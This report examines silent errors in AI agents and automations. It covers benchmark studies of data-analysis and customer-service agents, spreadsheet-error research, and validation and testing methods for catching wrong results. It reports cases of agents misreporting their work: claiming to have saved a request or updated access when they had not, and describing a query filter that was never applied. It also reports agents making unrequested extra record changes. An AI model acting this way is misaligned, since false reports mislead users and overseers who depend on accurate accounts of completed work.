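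The share of failures that are silent can rise as an agent improves. On the same tasks, Yan and colleagues' own system, RADAR, made 289 silent errors and failed to deliver on 24. That was 29% fewer silent errors and 71% fewer non-deliveries than DS-STAR, so an owner would be better off with RADAR. But silent errors made up 92% of the two combined for RADAR, compared with 83% for DS-STAR.

The researchers gave each silent error one of five primary labels: wrong scope or selection, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. They do not report how often two people would choose the same label, so the total of 405 is more reliable than the breakdown by label.

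Even the total could be too low or too high. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it missed partly wrong results that earned some marks. But benchmarks sometimes have faulty reference answers, as Spider-Realistic did, so a few of the 405 results may have been right.

DS-STAR had the lowest combined rate of silent errors and non-deliveries, 46.4%, among the six existing systems that the researchers compared with RADAR. The highest rate was 83.0%. All of them used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

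The larger problem is that benchmark tasks are not a sample of what people automate. The 1,054 tasks include questions about archaeology and wildfires, machine-learning exercises and 450 questions about financial data. The benchmark's designers class 84% of the financial questions as hard. DS-STAR correctly answered 86.1% of the easy ones and 22.8% of the hard ones, or 32.9% overall. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it would have scored about 54%. Nobody knows which mix matches the jobs end users give agents.

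### ThinkingBox: checking the records an agent leaves behind

Many automations change records instead of returning a number. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks an agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

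ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models on 507 tasks, with 20 attempts per task. The tasks come from five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank and a consultancy. One language model plays the customer or employee, and the agent under test can look up and change the organisation's records. At the end, a program compares the records with the expected ones. In 30 tasks, a model also checks what the agent told the customer.

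For 12 of the models, the researchers examined how failed attempts had ended. These models failed in 79,853 of 121,680 attempts:

| How the failed attempt ended | Attempts | Share of failures | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a final message and no open question | 67,763 | 84.9% | 55.7% |
| As above, after at least one call to a tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% | 53.1% |
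| As above, with no error from the last tool call | 53,697 | 67.2% | 44.1% |

The paper does not report what share of the attempts that looked complete were wrong, but its numbers imply a minimum of 56%. That minimum assumes that all 41,827 successful attempts passed the strictest test in the table, which would make 53,697 of 95,524 complete-looking attempts wrong. The share should be lower for a strong model. The 12 models succeeded in only 34% of attempts on average, while Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18, succeeded in 66.5%.

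Some attempts that ended cleanly may not have been silent errors, because the agent may have told the customer that it could not do the job. The strictest test also misses some silent errors. In one attempt, a bank employee asked for write access to an internal tool. The system returned an error because the employee already had read-only access, but the agent falsely told the employee that it had updated the access. This attempt would not count towards the 67.2%, because its last tool call failed.

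A failure that is silent to the customer may still be visible to the agent. Li and colleagues attribute 79.9% of failures to tool errors, unmet conditions or unsuccessful lookups from which the agent did not recover. In many of these cases, the agent had received a warning that it could have passed on to the customer.

In 43% of the failed attempts, the agent made an extra change, such as creating a duplicate record or altering an unrelated one. A customer who checks only for the requested change would miss these errors.

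One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. When each task was run 20 times, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of attempts, nearly as often as Claude Opus 5, but it was less consistent. Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks and none on 106, while GPT-5.4 passed all 20 on 128 and none on 45. On the other 334 tasks, about two thirds of the total, GPT-5.4 passed some attempts and failed others. Someone who carefully checks one result and then has the agent repeat the job every week could easily have checked one of the successful runs. A saved script varies less because it runs the same code each time, but any mistake in that code also recurs.

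The researchers based the tasks on confidential support cases but do not consider them a representative sample of office work. They also removed tasks with more than one defensible outcome, so the results leave out many ambiguous requests. On the 477 tasks where the program checks only the records, an agent passes if it makes the right change, even if it then describes that change wrongly.

### Where the 78% figure comes from

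*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, on 50 airline customer-service tasks, each run five times. The model failed in 176 of the 250 runs. In 78% of those failures, the booking records ended up wrong without any tool raising an error. These silent failures made up about 55% of all runs. This result is the source of the much broader claim that 78% of AI agents' failures are silent.

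The result depends on the airline's tools as well as the model. The tools carry out any correctly written request, so the agent can cancel a booking against the airline's policy without raising an error. The researchers also tried a retail version of the test, in which the tools enforce many of the shop's rules. There, a forbidden cancellation raises an error and changes nothing.

Kessler (2026), in *78% of AI Agent Failures Are Invisible*, applies the figure to AI agents in general and credits it to Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but it comes from a paper by an independent researcher and researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kessler later acknowledges that the figure is specific to GPT-4o mini and one benchmark.

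The article then treats 70.4% as the share of tool calls that failed, when it is the share of whole runs that failed. It multiplies an assumed eight tool calls per session by 70.4% and by 78% to get about 4.4 silent errors per session, but a run with eight calls may fail because of just one of them.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports a nearly identical number for chatbot conversations. An AI model labeled 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and identified some kind of failure in 62,557. Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. However, 63% of all the conversations contained only one message from the user, who never had a chance to object to the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Some users may also have noticed a mistake and left without mentioning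 it.

### The measurements side by side

Studies have also found silent errors by agents in specialised fields. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat, ICML 2026) tested an agent system called CMBAgent on astrophysics tasks. When CMBAgent had one attempt at a task, its main failure was valid code that produced plausible but inaccurate results. Background information about the field raised its score from almost 0 to 0.85. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs on security-related programming tasks.

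The last column of this table converts each rate to a share of all runs where possible:

| Source | Date | Task | System | Denominator | Rate | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | September 2026 | Data analysis | DS-STAR | 580 runs that scored zero | 69.8% | 38.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | September 2026 | Data analysis | RADAR | 1,030 delivered results | 28.1% | 27.4% |
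| Li and colleagues | August 2026 | Customer and staff requests | 12 models in ThinkingBox | 79,853 failed attempts | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Reddy and colleagues | July 2026 | Airline customer service | GPT-4o mini | 176 failed runs | 78% | About 55% |
| Potts and Sudhof | March 2026 | Conversations from 2023 and 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 62,557 failed conversations | 79% | 49.4% |
| *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* | September 2026 | Programming with a security focus | Seven agent frameworks | 1,030 runs | 16.5% | 16.5% |
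| Rawat | 2026 | Astrophysics | CMBAgent | 18 tasks | Main type of failure with one attempt | Not given |

The four rates that use failures as the denominator lie between 67% and 79%, but this agreement is largely a coincidence because the rates are based on different definitions of a silent failure. Yan and colleagues counted wrong results that looked normal, Reddy and colleagues counted wrong records without any tool error, and Potts and Sudhof counted conversations without a complaint. For ThinkingBox, the table counts attempts that ended without a question or a final tool error. The same run could be silent by one definition and not by another.

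The shares of all runs are easier to interpret, but they depend heavily on how hard the tasks were and how good the model was. The GDP.xlsx results don't fit in the table because the pass rates don't separate silent errors from other failures.

### How often people make such errors

Human scores on KramaBench, one of the benchmarks in Yan and colleagues' audit, help put these rates in context. Human experts scored 0.768 out of 1 on its 104 tasks, while RADAR scored 0.723 and DS-STAR scored 0.484. The experts also lost almost a quarter of the marks, but the scores do not show how many of their mistakes were silent.

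There is far more data on spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people each built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells contained an error. Rates were similar in four large collections of professional software inspections, where 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code contained an error.

Small error rates add up here as they do over the fields of an invoice, because a spreadsheet passes results from one formula to the next. If a total depends on n cells and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

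| Cells that the total depends on | Chance of an error if 1% of cells are wrong | Chance of an error if 3.9% of cells are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 33% |
| 25 | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% |

The calculation applies to formulas that someone wrote separately. If the café owner writes "price times quantity" once and copies it down 300 rows, a mistake in it affects all 300 rows, but the owner had only one chance to make it. The table also assumes that errors never cancel out.

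*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reviews laboratory experiments in which 51% of 1,170 spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. In one experiment, error rates did not differ significantly between students and people with at least 250 hours of experience building spreadsheets. The 51% does not show that people do worse than DS-STAR, because the participants' tasks differed from DS-STAR's.

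Reported error rates vary much more for spreadsheets in real use. Panko's review from 2000 reports errors in 24% of 367 audited spreadsheets, but in 91% of the 54 audited in 1997 or later. Better auditing methods explain part of the difference. A single 1992 audit, which covered 273 of the 367 spreadsheets, explains another part. Its auditors worked for the British tax authorities and recorded only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment, which they found in 11% of the files. By 2016, Panko was reporting errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets.

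### Objections to the spreadsheet figures

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) argues that such averages are not reliable. It examines an earlier version of Panko's summary, which reported errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets and in an average of 5.2% of cells. Three of the summary's seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about what they counted as an error.

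The 5.2% cell error rate depended mainly on one source, which supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets for which a rate was reported. Its auditors had raised "issues" with 6.9% of the formulas in first drafts, but nobody reported how many of these were actual errors. The developers then revised the models six times on average before completing them. These problems matter less for the share of spreadsheets with errors, which Panko put at 94% in 2016. Without those 30 files, the share would still be about 91%.

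Powell and colleagues also object to how researchers define errors. Some researchers count only quantitative errors, which make a number wrong now. Others also count qualitative errors, such as typing a tax rate directly into a formula, which gives the right result until the rate changes. In an audit of three large workbooks, only 241 of 1,832 faulty cells had quantitative errors. The error rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. Consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors, far below the 94% figure.

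Classifying errors by cause is even harder. If a finished spreadsheet adds up the wrong rows, its author may have mistyped the range or misunderstood what the total should include, and the file looks the same in both cases. Powell and colleagues therefore want researchers to show that different people classify the same error the same way. Yan and colleagues' five labels for agent errors have not passed such a test either.

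Laboratory tasks also differ from real use. A participant builds a small spreadsheet alone and rarely uses it again, whereas a team may spend several months building a company's spreadsheet. Repeated use can reveal mistakes, but it can also add new ones. In one experiment, people who later changed the inputs of a spreadsheet they had built corrected 39% of their typing and pointing errors but also made new errors.

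Despite these objections, Powell and colleagues do not believe that errors are rare. No study of actual spreadsheets had found them to be rare or harmless. Inspectors also miss many errors. According to Panko's later review, inspectors in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants found an average of 60% of the errors.

### Missing data from everyday use

No published study seems to have measured how often end users' automations return wrong results in everyday use. Potts and Sudhof analysed real conversations, not automations. Wu followed a working assistant for eight weeks, but counted incidents instead of the share of runs that went wrong. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes closer to everyday jobs because its tasks are based on real workflow patterns from Zapier, a service for connecting apps. To estimate a rate for Zapier's users from results on these tasks, researchers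 would also need to know how often people run each kind of workflow.

A company that runs many automations could count crashes from its logs, but not wrong results. Someone who knows what each owner wanted would have to check a random sample of results against the original data. Asking owners how often their results are wrong would not be enough. In one experiment that Panko describes, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error in a spreadsheet, but 86% of participants had made one.

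Researchers would also need to decide whether to count automations or runs. Suppose ten café owners each run a weekly script for a year, and one script gives wrong totals for the last 26 weeks. Then 10% of the automations have given wrong totals, but only 5% of the runs (26 of 520). Neither rate reflects the size of the errors, so a total that is 20 pence too low counts the same as one that is £700 too low.

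Newer models have reduced failures, but unevenly. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 68% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34%, but GPT-6 Astra failed in 42%, compared with 35% for the older GPT-5.4. The software around the model also matters. On KramaBench, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna raised DS-STAR's score only from 0.484 to 0.530, while RADAR scored 0.723 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

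There is less evidence on whether the remaining failures are becoming easier to notice. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old user messages to four newer models. These models failed much less often than the original models, and most of their failures were still invisible. But they gave only single answers to messages written years earlier, so users had no chance to reply and complain.

A better model also doesn't fix a script that is already running. If an older model wrote the café script in March and misinterpreted which week's orders to count, the script will keep counting the wrong week's orders until someone has it rewritten.

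## Checks that a program can run on its own data and steps

A script can check its own data on every run, then warn the owner or hold back the result if it finds a problem. A deterministic check is ordinary code that compares two things and always gives the same answer for the same data. It doesn't need a language model to judge whether the result looks reasonable.

Some checks test an invariant, a condition that every correct result must meet. For example, every product that the café ordered must have a price. Other checks test an expectation, such as no price changing by more than half in a week. Correct data can break an expectation, so failing this kind of check is a reason to investigate but does not prove an error.

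### Eight checks for the café script

What a check can catch depends on what it compares:

| What it compares | Check in the café script | Error it catches | Error it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual and expected counts | The price list has 240 rows, the number stated on the website | The script stops after page 10 | Page 10 arrives three times, and pages 11 and 12 never do |
| A total and an independent source | The cost of a month's orders matches the supplier's monthly statement | The join drops 30 order lines | One mistake adds £50 and another removes £50 |
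| Keys within one table | Each product code appears once in the price list | Oat milk is listed twice, so its orders count double | 40 products are missing |
| Keys across two tables | Every code in the order sheet is in the price list | Some codes have lost their leading zeros | The café's number 17 is oat milk, and the supplier's is napkins |
| Values and a permitted range | Every price is between £0.10 and £100 | The script replaces "call us" with zero | Oat milk costs £10.80 because the price is now per case |
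| Missing values and a permitted rate | At most 2% of products have no price | After a redesign, the script no longer finds the prices | The script replaces unreadable prices with zero |
| The data's date and the run's date | The newest invoice is at most ten days old | The supplier has moved its invoices to a portal | The script takes 10% off prices that already include the discount |
| This run and earlier runs | No price has changed by more than 50% since last week | Oat milk jumps from £1.80 to £10.80 | The total has left out tax since the first run |

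Several errors in the last column fail a different check. If page 10 arrives three times, for instance, the row count is right but the product codes repeat. A zero price counts as a value, so it passes the check for missing prices but fails the range check.

Of the eight checks, only the comparison with the monthly statement would reveal the double discount and the missing tax. It is the strongest check because the supplier calculates the statement without the script. But the statement may arrive weeks after the first wrong email, and many jobs have no such figure, since an owner who already received a trusted total every Monday wouldn't need the script.

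Comparisons with earlier runs work better on individual prices than on the final total. Suppose the weekly total averages £4,300 with a standard deviation of £400, and the script warns the owner when a total is more than three standard deviations from the average. It would accept anything from £3,100 to £5,500. The case price for oat milk makes that product's price six times as high but adds only £108 to the total, far too little to notice. Even losing a sixth of the orders would leave a total of about £3,600, within the accepted range.

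### From control totals to tests for data

Comparing counts and totals is an old method in data processing. According to the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, a control sheet for a batch of documents should state the number of documents and the total of a key field. Comparing these figures with what the computer processed helps show whether every transaction was entered.

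Data engineers later adapted unit tests, which programmers write to check small pieces of code. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Amazon, now known as Deequ, for writing "unit tests" for data. In its example, a video service collects logs of what people watched. One check gets the number of existing titles from another service and fails if the logs contain more titles than that. Others compare the number of new records with the average for earlier batches, giving a warning at three standard deviations from the average and an error at four. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), from Google, argues that monitoring the data deserves as much attention as improving the algorithms that learn from it.

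Such checks are now standard in data tools. dbt, a tool for building tables in databases, comes with four. According to dbt's *About data tests property*, they detect duplicates, missing values, values outside a permitted list, and keys without a match in another table. The check for unmatched keys skips blanks, so an order line without a product code would pass unless the owner also turned on the check for missing values. dbt can also give a warning or an error when the newest data is older than a chosen limit, according to its *freshness* documentation.

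Scrapers have similar tools, such as Spidermon, which can mark a scraping job as failed if it returns too few items. The example in Spidermon's *Monitoring your jobs* sets the minimum at 100, so a job that returned only 200 of the café supplier's 240 products would pass. A minimum is useful when nobody knows the exact number, but it catches only major failures unless it is close to the true number.

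Schelter and colleagues also distinguish between a valid value and a true one. For example, a check for permitted colours would reject "XL" but accept "blue" for a product that is red. Most range and format checks have this weakness, which is why the oat milk price of £10.80 passes.

### How strict to be

A check that is too strict raises so many false alarms that the owner stops reading them. Even a modest limit can raise too many if the script applies it many times. Suppose a script flags any price that changes by more than half in a week, and one price in a thousand really does change that much. With 240 products, the check would raise at least one false alarm in about 21% of weeks, or about 11 weeks a year.

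A program can set the limits from earlier runs. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this for data pipelines at Microsoft. In the paper's simplest example, every past run has produced exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, so a run with ten rows is probably wrong. More generally, the system calculates a statistic for a column, such as its average or its share of missing values, and checks that it falls within a lower and an upper limit. The system chooses both the statistics and the limits, aiming to catch as many problems as possible without exceeding a set rate of false alarms, such as 0.01%.

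This work was partly motivated by a problem at Google, where a program changed the unit for the age of web documents from days to hours. The age of a 30-day-old document became 720, and no error occurred. Comparing the data with earlier runs catches a change this large. On 2,000 real pipelines, the system did better than commercial tools with fixed settings, which raised few false alarms but missed many problems. In numerical data, the hardest errors to detect were single digits that had changed or disappeared, because they may barely affect a column's statistics.

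The researchers designed the system to work with only a few days of history. A daily pipeline completes seven runs in a week, but the café script would need almost two months, and any error in its first runs would become part of what counts as normal.

Another approach is to derive the checks from the code that uses the data. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails customers about completed bookings, and so needs an email address for every completed booking but not for the others. Checks based only on a data sample missed this rule and rejected a harmless unfamiliar country code. PrismaDV uses a language model to read the program, list its assumptions about the data and write deterministic checks for them.

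The researchers damaged small parts of five datasets and ran 60 programs on the results. This gave 1,500 combinations of program and data, of which 673 were harmful and 827 were safe because the damage did not affect that program:

| Source of the checks | False alarms on safe data | Harmful data missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ's automatic suggestions | 693 of 827 (84%) | 113 of 673 (17%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 of 827 (14%) | 305 of 673 (45%) |

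Of the combinations that Deequ's suggestions rejected, 44.7% were harmful, almost the same as the share among all 1,500. In this test, a Deequ alarm therefore did not help predict whether the program would be affected. A PrismaDV alarm was right 77% of the time, but PrismaDV missed nearly half of the harmful data. False alarms would be rarer in everyday use, because most incoming data is undamaged. Language models wrote the 60 programs and people reviewed them, so the test may not represent the scripts that owners run.

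A script can respond to a failed check according to how reliable that check is. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, which checks the data that online services return to an agent. Some of its checks are exact, meaning that any service working correctly will pass them. For a list of records, these confirm that each record meets the requested filter, that none repeats and that the length matches the total reported by the service. Other checks are derived from examples of good replies and can raise false alarms. SilentGuard withholds the data if a check with a low enough estimated false-alarm rate fails. If only less reliable checks fail, it passes the data on with a warning.

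An exact check would catch the search for companies with "51-200" employees that silently ignored the size filter, if each record included the company's size. It would miss the search for "vice_president" that returned nothing, because an empty list has no records to check.

### RADAR: checking the steps of an analysis

RADAR, the data-analysis system developed by Yan and colleagues, also checks the agent's steps. It first searches the available files for evidence relevant to the question, and records where each piece came from and how much of the source it has inspected. The agent then works through eight types of operation:

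| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Discover | Finds relevant files |
| Bash | Inspects files with system commands |
| Scan | Loads a table |
| UnionScan | Stacks several tables |
| Probe | Reports a column's values, range and share of blanks |
| Query | Runs a database query |
| Python | Runs other code |
| Answer | Submits the result |

In RADAR, the agent must state the details of each operation, which for a query include the tables it uses and a name for the result. RADAR records details of each result, such as its columns and number of rows, so that it can check later steps against them. For example, if a query uses a column name that appears in none of its tables, RADAR rejects the query before it runs.

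RADAR also stops a query that would combine two multi-row tables without a rule for pairing their rows. The agent must either supply the rule or request every combination. This check prevented the 25-row table of mismatched rankings.

Another check concerns filters on text. Suppose an agent wants only the rows where the country is "United States", but the table uses "USA". The query would run and return nothing. RADAR may reject it only if it has a complete list of the column's values, which it defines as follows:

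Complete(T, c) ⟺ 0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here T is the table, c is the column, and L is the list of values that Probe returned. The column has d distinct non-blank values, and RADAR will list at most τ values in full. |L| is the length of the list, and |set(L)| is the number of distinct values in it. If both equal d, the list contains every value exactly once.

If the complete list of values is "USA" and "Canada", a query for "United States" cannot match any row, so RADAR rejects it before it runs and shows the agent the two values. But if the agent has seen only the first 20 rows, "United States" might appear in a later row, so RADAR lets the query run. Without this distinction, the check would block many correct queries for rare values.

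Such checks could catch only some of the errors in the faulty query about women with accounts at the Jesenik branch. With complete lists of the values in the two filtered columns, RADAR could reject both faulty filters, "jesenik" and "Female". It would have no such reason to reject the incorrect match between client numbers and account numbers, since both of those columns exist and the query includes a pairing rule. An agent that fixed only what RADAR rejected would get 23 instead of the correct 26.

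When the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive, RADAR gives feedback without rejecting anything. If a query with a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR looks up the relevant values and keys and shows them to the agent. The agent decides whether the empty result is right, as it would be in a week without returned goods. For queries that fail to run, RADAR can also use a language model to attempt a repair, but it discards any repair that uses different data sources.

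RADAR skips a check if it lacks the necessary observations or if the check doesn't support the query's form. A query that passes may therefore not have been fully checked. Yan and colleagues describe the checks on joins and filters only for database queries, so an agent that merges two tables in Python may well bypass them.

### What the checks changed

RADAR produced 289 silent errors on the 1,054 benchmark tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, but the improvement varied by type of error. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, while wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. As a result, wrong scope or selection rose from about 42% to 56% of all silent errors.

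The two systems differ in more than their checks, so Yan and colleagues also tested RADAR with parts switched off:

| Version | Silent errors in 1,054 tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete RADAR | 289 |
| Without checks, feedback and repair | 377 |
| Without the initial evidence from the files | 409 |

Switching off the checks, feedback and repair together added 88 silent errors. Withholding the initial evidence added 120, which brought RADAR back to about the level of DS-STAR. Showing the agent the right parts of the files therefore mattered at least as much as checking its steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of feedback and repair.

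Removing the checks lowered accuracy most on the benchmark of financial questions, from 52.4% to 42.2%. But on the 72 easy questions in that benchmark, complete RADAR scored 80.6% and DS-STAR scored 86.1%, a difference of four questions, so the extra structure may not help with simple jobs. RADAR still cost less than DS-STAR on the 104 KramaBench tasks, at $1.16 in total compared with $3.47.

Errors of scope are hard to catch with these checks because the wrong selection is usually valid. A filter for "2024" passes if the table contains 2024, even if the question was about 2025. A missing filter is even harder to detect because the query contains no value to look up. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports excluding trial accounts although its query includes them. Another agent might select patients by visit date instead of diagnosis. Both queries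 use real columns and run without errors.

Suppose the café's order sheet marks each line as "delivered" or "cancelled", and the script adds up every line. A capable agent that saw a complete list of the column's values might exclude the cancelled orders. But a program couldn't reject the query based on that list, because another owner might want the value of all orders placed. Once the owner has stated that cancelled orders don't count, a one-line check can enforce that rule.

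### A quality score for scrapers

Collecting data from the web calls for similar checks. Chen (2026), in *Making Failure Safe*, proposes a framework in which a language model doesn't write the scraper's code. It chooses among six types of collector, such as one for lists or one for files, and fills in a form with web addresses, selectors and field names. A fixed program then carries out the instructions. Before a full run, the framework tries them on a small sample and scores the result:

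S = 0.35 × structure + 0.25 × content + 0.20 × relevance + 0.10 × attachments + 0.10 × execution

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and a scraper passes if S is at least 0.60. The rules make it possible to work out how the score would treat two faulty versions of the café's price list, which should contain a code, a name and a price for each of 240 products. One version has only 200 products, and the other has all 240 but no prices:

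| Part | What it measures | 200 complete products | 240 products without prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Share of expected fields that are valid | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Content | Share of fields with enough non-empty values | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Relevance | Overlap between requested and collected fields | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Attachments | Share of expected files that are valid, or 1 if there are none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
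| Execution | 1 for no errors, 0.5 for partial failure, 0 for total failure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **S** | | **1.00** | **0.73** |

The list with 40 missing products gets a perfect score, because no part of the score compares the row count with an expected count. A list with one complete product would get the same score. If the scraper logged an error on page 11, the execution part could fall to 0.5, but S would still be 0.95. The trial run also covers only a limited number of pages, so it might end before the page where the scraper would later stop.

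The list without prices also passes, although it is useless for calculating costs, because a weighted average lets good results in some parts offset a fatal fault in another. A separate rule that every product must have a price would prevent this, and comparing the number of rows with the 240 stated on the website would reveal the missing rows.

The score catches some faults that don't cause errors. Chen tested the framework on 80 tasks with real web sources. The framework ran without errors on 80% of the tasks but reached the pass mark on only 50%, so at least 24 tasks ran without errors but failed the quality check.

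A language model that read the pages afresh on every run did considerably better:

| | Chen's framework | Language model on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 0.563 | 0.705 |
| Tasks that passed | 50% | 81% |
| Average time | 5.1 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Tokens per run | 0 | 3,412 |

Language model providers charge by the token, which is a piece of text. Chen scored both systems by the same rules, which don't count rows, so neither average shows how many records were missing.

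In return for the lower quality, the owner gets a scraper that follows the same instructions every week. Any change in its output comes from the source or the connection, so comparisons with earlier runs are easier to interpret. The cost saving matters less for a café, since a few thousand tokens a week cost very little. Chen did not test the framework over many scheduled runs, so the experiment shows the loss of quality but not how well the scraper works over time.

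When the score is too low, the framework turns the faults into constraints for the next attempt and keeps a list of selectors and other settings that have already failed. In another experiment, Chen planted faults in the instructions for 138 tasks. Only one passed without correction, but all of them passed with it, after about two rounds on average. These were known types of fault with a working repair available, so the result doesn't mean the framework can fix any scraper. Correction also depends on the score, so 40 missing products would not trigger it when S is already 1.00.

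### Rules that nobody stated

A check can catch only violations of what someone stated or a program observed. The supplier stated that there were 240 products, and RADAR observed that the column contained only "USA" and "Canada". If the website's count is out of date, a check against it will reject a complete list or accept an incomplete one.

Observing past runs can't replace a statement of what the owner wants. If the café script has left out tax since its first run, its totals still agree with one another, the codes match and the prices are in range. More history would only make the wrong total look more normal. The owner could give the script a rule, such as "the total should match what I pay the supplier", and the script could then compare its total with the supplier's statement. FlowCheck helps people state rules of this kind for web applications.

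But people can't state every rule in advance. While the supplier priced everything by the carton, the café owner had no reason to check that pack sizes stayed the same. A limit on price changes happens to catch the switch to a case of six. If the supplier had instead replaced the one-litre carton with a 750-millilitre one at the same price, every check in the café script would have passed, and the owner would have unknowingly paid a third more per litre.

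## Detecting errors by comparing runs and asking a second model

An owner who can't say what the total should be may still know how it should change when the input changes. The owner can also look for errors by having several programs do the same job and comparing their results, or by asking a language model to judge a result. None of these methods requires a reference answer, but each can repeat mistakes that the original script made.

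### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic testing means running a program again on altered input and checking that the output changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method. Testers usually learn nothing more from a test that finds no error, so the paper proposed building new tests from such tests. In one example, a program solves a system of equations, and substituting the solution into the equations confirms that it is right. Swapping two of the equations shouldn't affect the solution, but after the swap the program reports that there is none, which reveals a bug that had not affected the first run.

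Chen and colleagues intended the method for programs in everyday use as well as for testing before release. In everyday use, the extra runs must not alter live data, so the café script would need to work on copies of its files and not email the totals from the extra runs.

A rule about how the output should respond is a metamorphic relation. Here are three for the café's cost of goods, before delivery charges and credits:

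| Change to the input | Expected effect on the cost | An error that breaks the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows of the order sheet | No change | The script reads only the first 250 of the 300 order lines |
| Double every price in the price list | The cost doubles | The script uses old saved prices for some products |
| Add an order for 10 cartons of oat milk at £1.80 | The cost rises by £18 | The price list has oat milk twice, so the cost rises by £36 |

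The oat milk test reveals nothing about the other 239 products, but a program can repeat it for each of them.

A script that wrongly counts cancelled orders satisfies all three relations. Shuffling the rows leaves its total unchanged, doubling the prices doubles it, and adding the new order raises it by £18. A fourth relation, that adding a cancelled order should not change the total, would catch the mistake. But an owner would have to think of cancelled orders to come up with that relation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method generally requires knowledge of the subject.

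The method can also reveal missing pages when the website doesn't show a product count. Suppose the script reads only 10 of the 12 pages, and the supplier's website can sort products by name from A to Z or from Z to A. The script misses the last 40 products in the first order and the first 40 in the second. Both lists have 200 rows, but 80 products appear in only one of them.

### Can owners think of such relations?

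Poon, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, gave five people without IT training a one-hour lesson in metamorphic testing. The participants used spreadsheets at work but had not built the five they were to test, which contained real mistakes made by the people who built them. Each participant spent about an hour per spreadsheet looking for metamorphic relations.

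Together they found 43 relations, many as simple as the café's. For a spreadsheet on air pollution, for instance, reordering the measurements should leave the average unchanged, and multiplying them all by a number should multiply the average by the same number. The researchers tested each relation with five pairs of random inputs. About a third of the relations and about a quarter of the input pairs exposed a mistake, and every type of mistake in the spreadsheets broke at least one relation.

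Incorrect ranges and cell references were the hardest errors to detect. Each participant found 43% of the relations on average, so one owner working alone would probably miss many useful ones. Because all five spreadsheets were faulty, the experiment could not show how often people write a relation that a correct spreadsheet would break.

### Agreement between 50 scripts

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and compares their results. This used to take a lot of work because somebody had to write the program twice, but a language model can now write many versions from one request.

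Suppose a model writes 50 café scripts independently, and the owner runs them all on last week's data:

| Total | Scripts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| £4,320 | 31 | Counted orders placed last week |
| £4,150 | 12 | Counted orders that arrived last week |
| £4,000 | 4 | Dropped some order lines and repeated others |
| Three other totals | 3 | Made a different mistake each |

The agreement score is the share of scripts in the largest group with the same output, here 31 of 50, or 62%. A system that requires at least 60% agreement would return £4,320, and one that requires 70% would return nothing. The 62% is not the probability that £4,320 is right. If the owner meant orders that arrived last week, the 12 scripts in the second group are right and the 31 in the largest group are wrong. In that case, the table is most useful for showing the owner two readings of the request.

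The scripts' results matter here, not their text, because two scripts can look different and behave the same. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that when a language model grouped programs by the apparent meaning of their text, it put all of a task's programs into one group for over 80% of the Python and database tasks. A score based on these groups hardly varies, so it can't separate right programs from wrong ones.

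The size of a disagreement can matter too. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also accounts for how far apart the groups are. For a café, two totals that differ by 20 pence are less worrying than two that differ by £700. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) instead scores each program by its average agreement with the others, so every script in the largest café group scores 62%.

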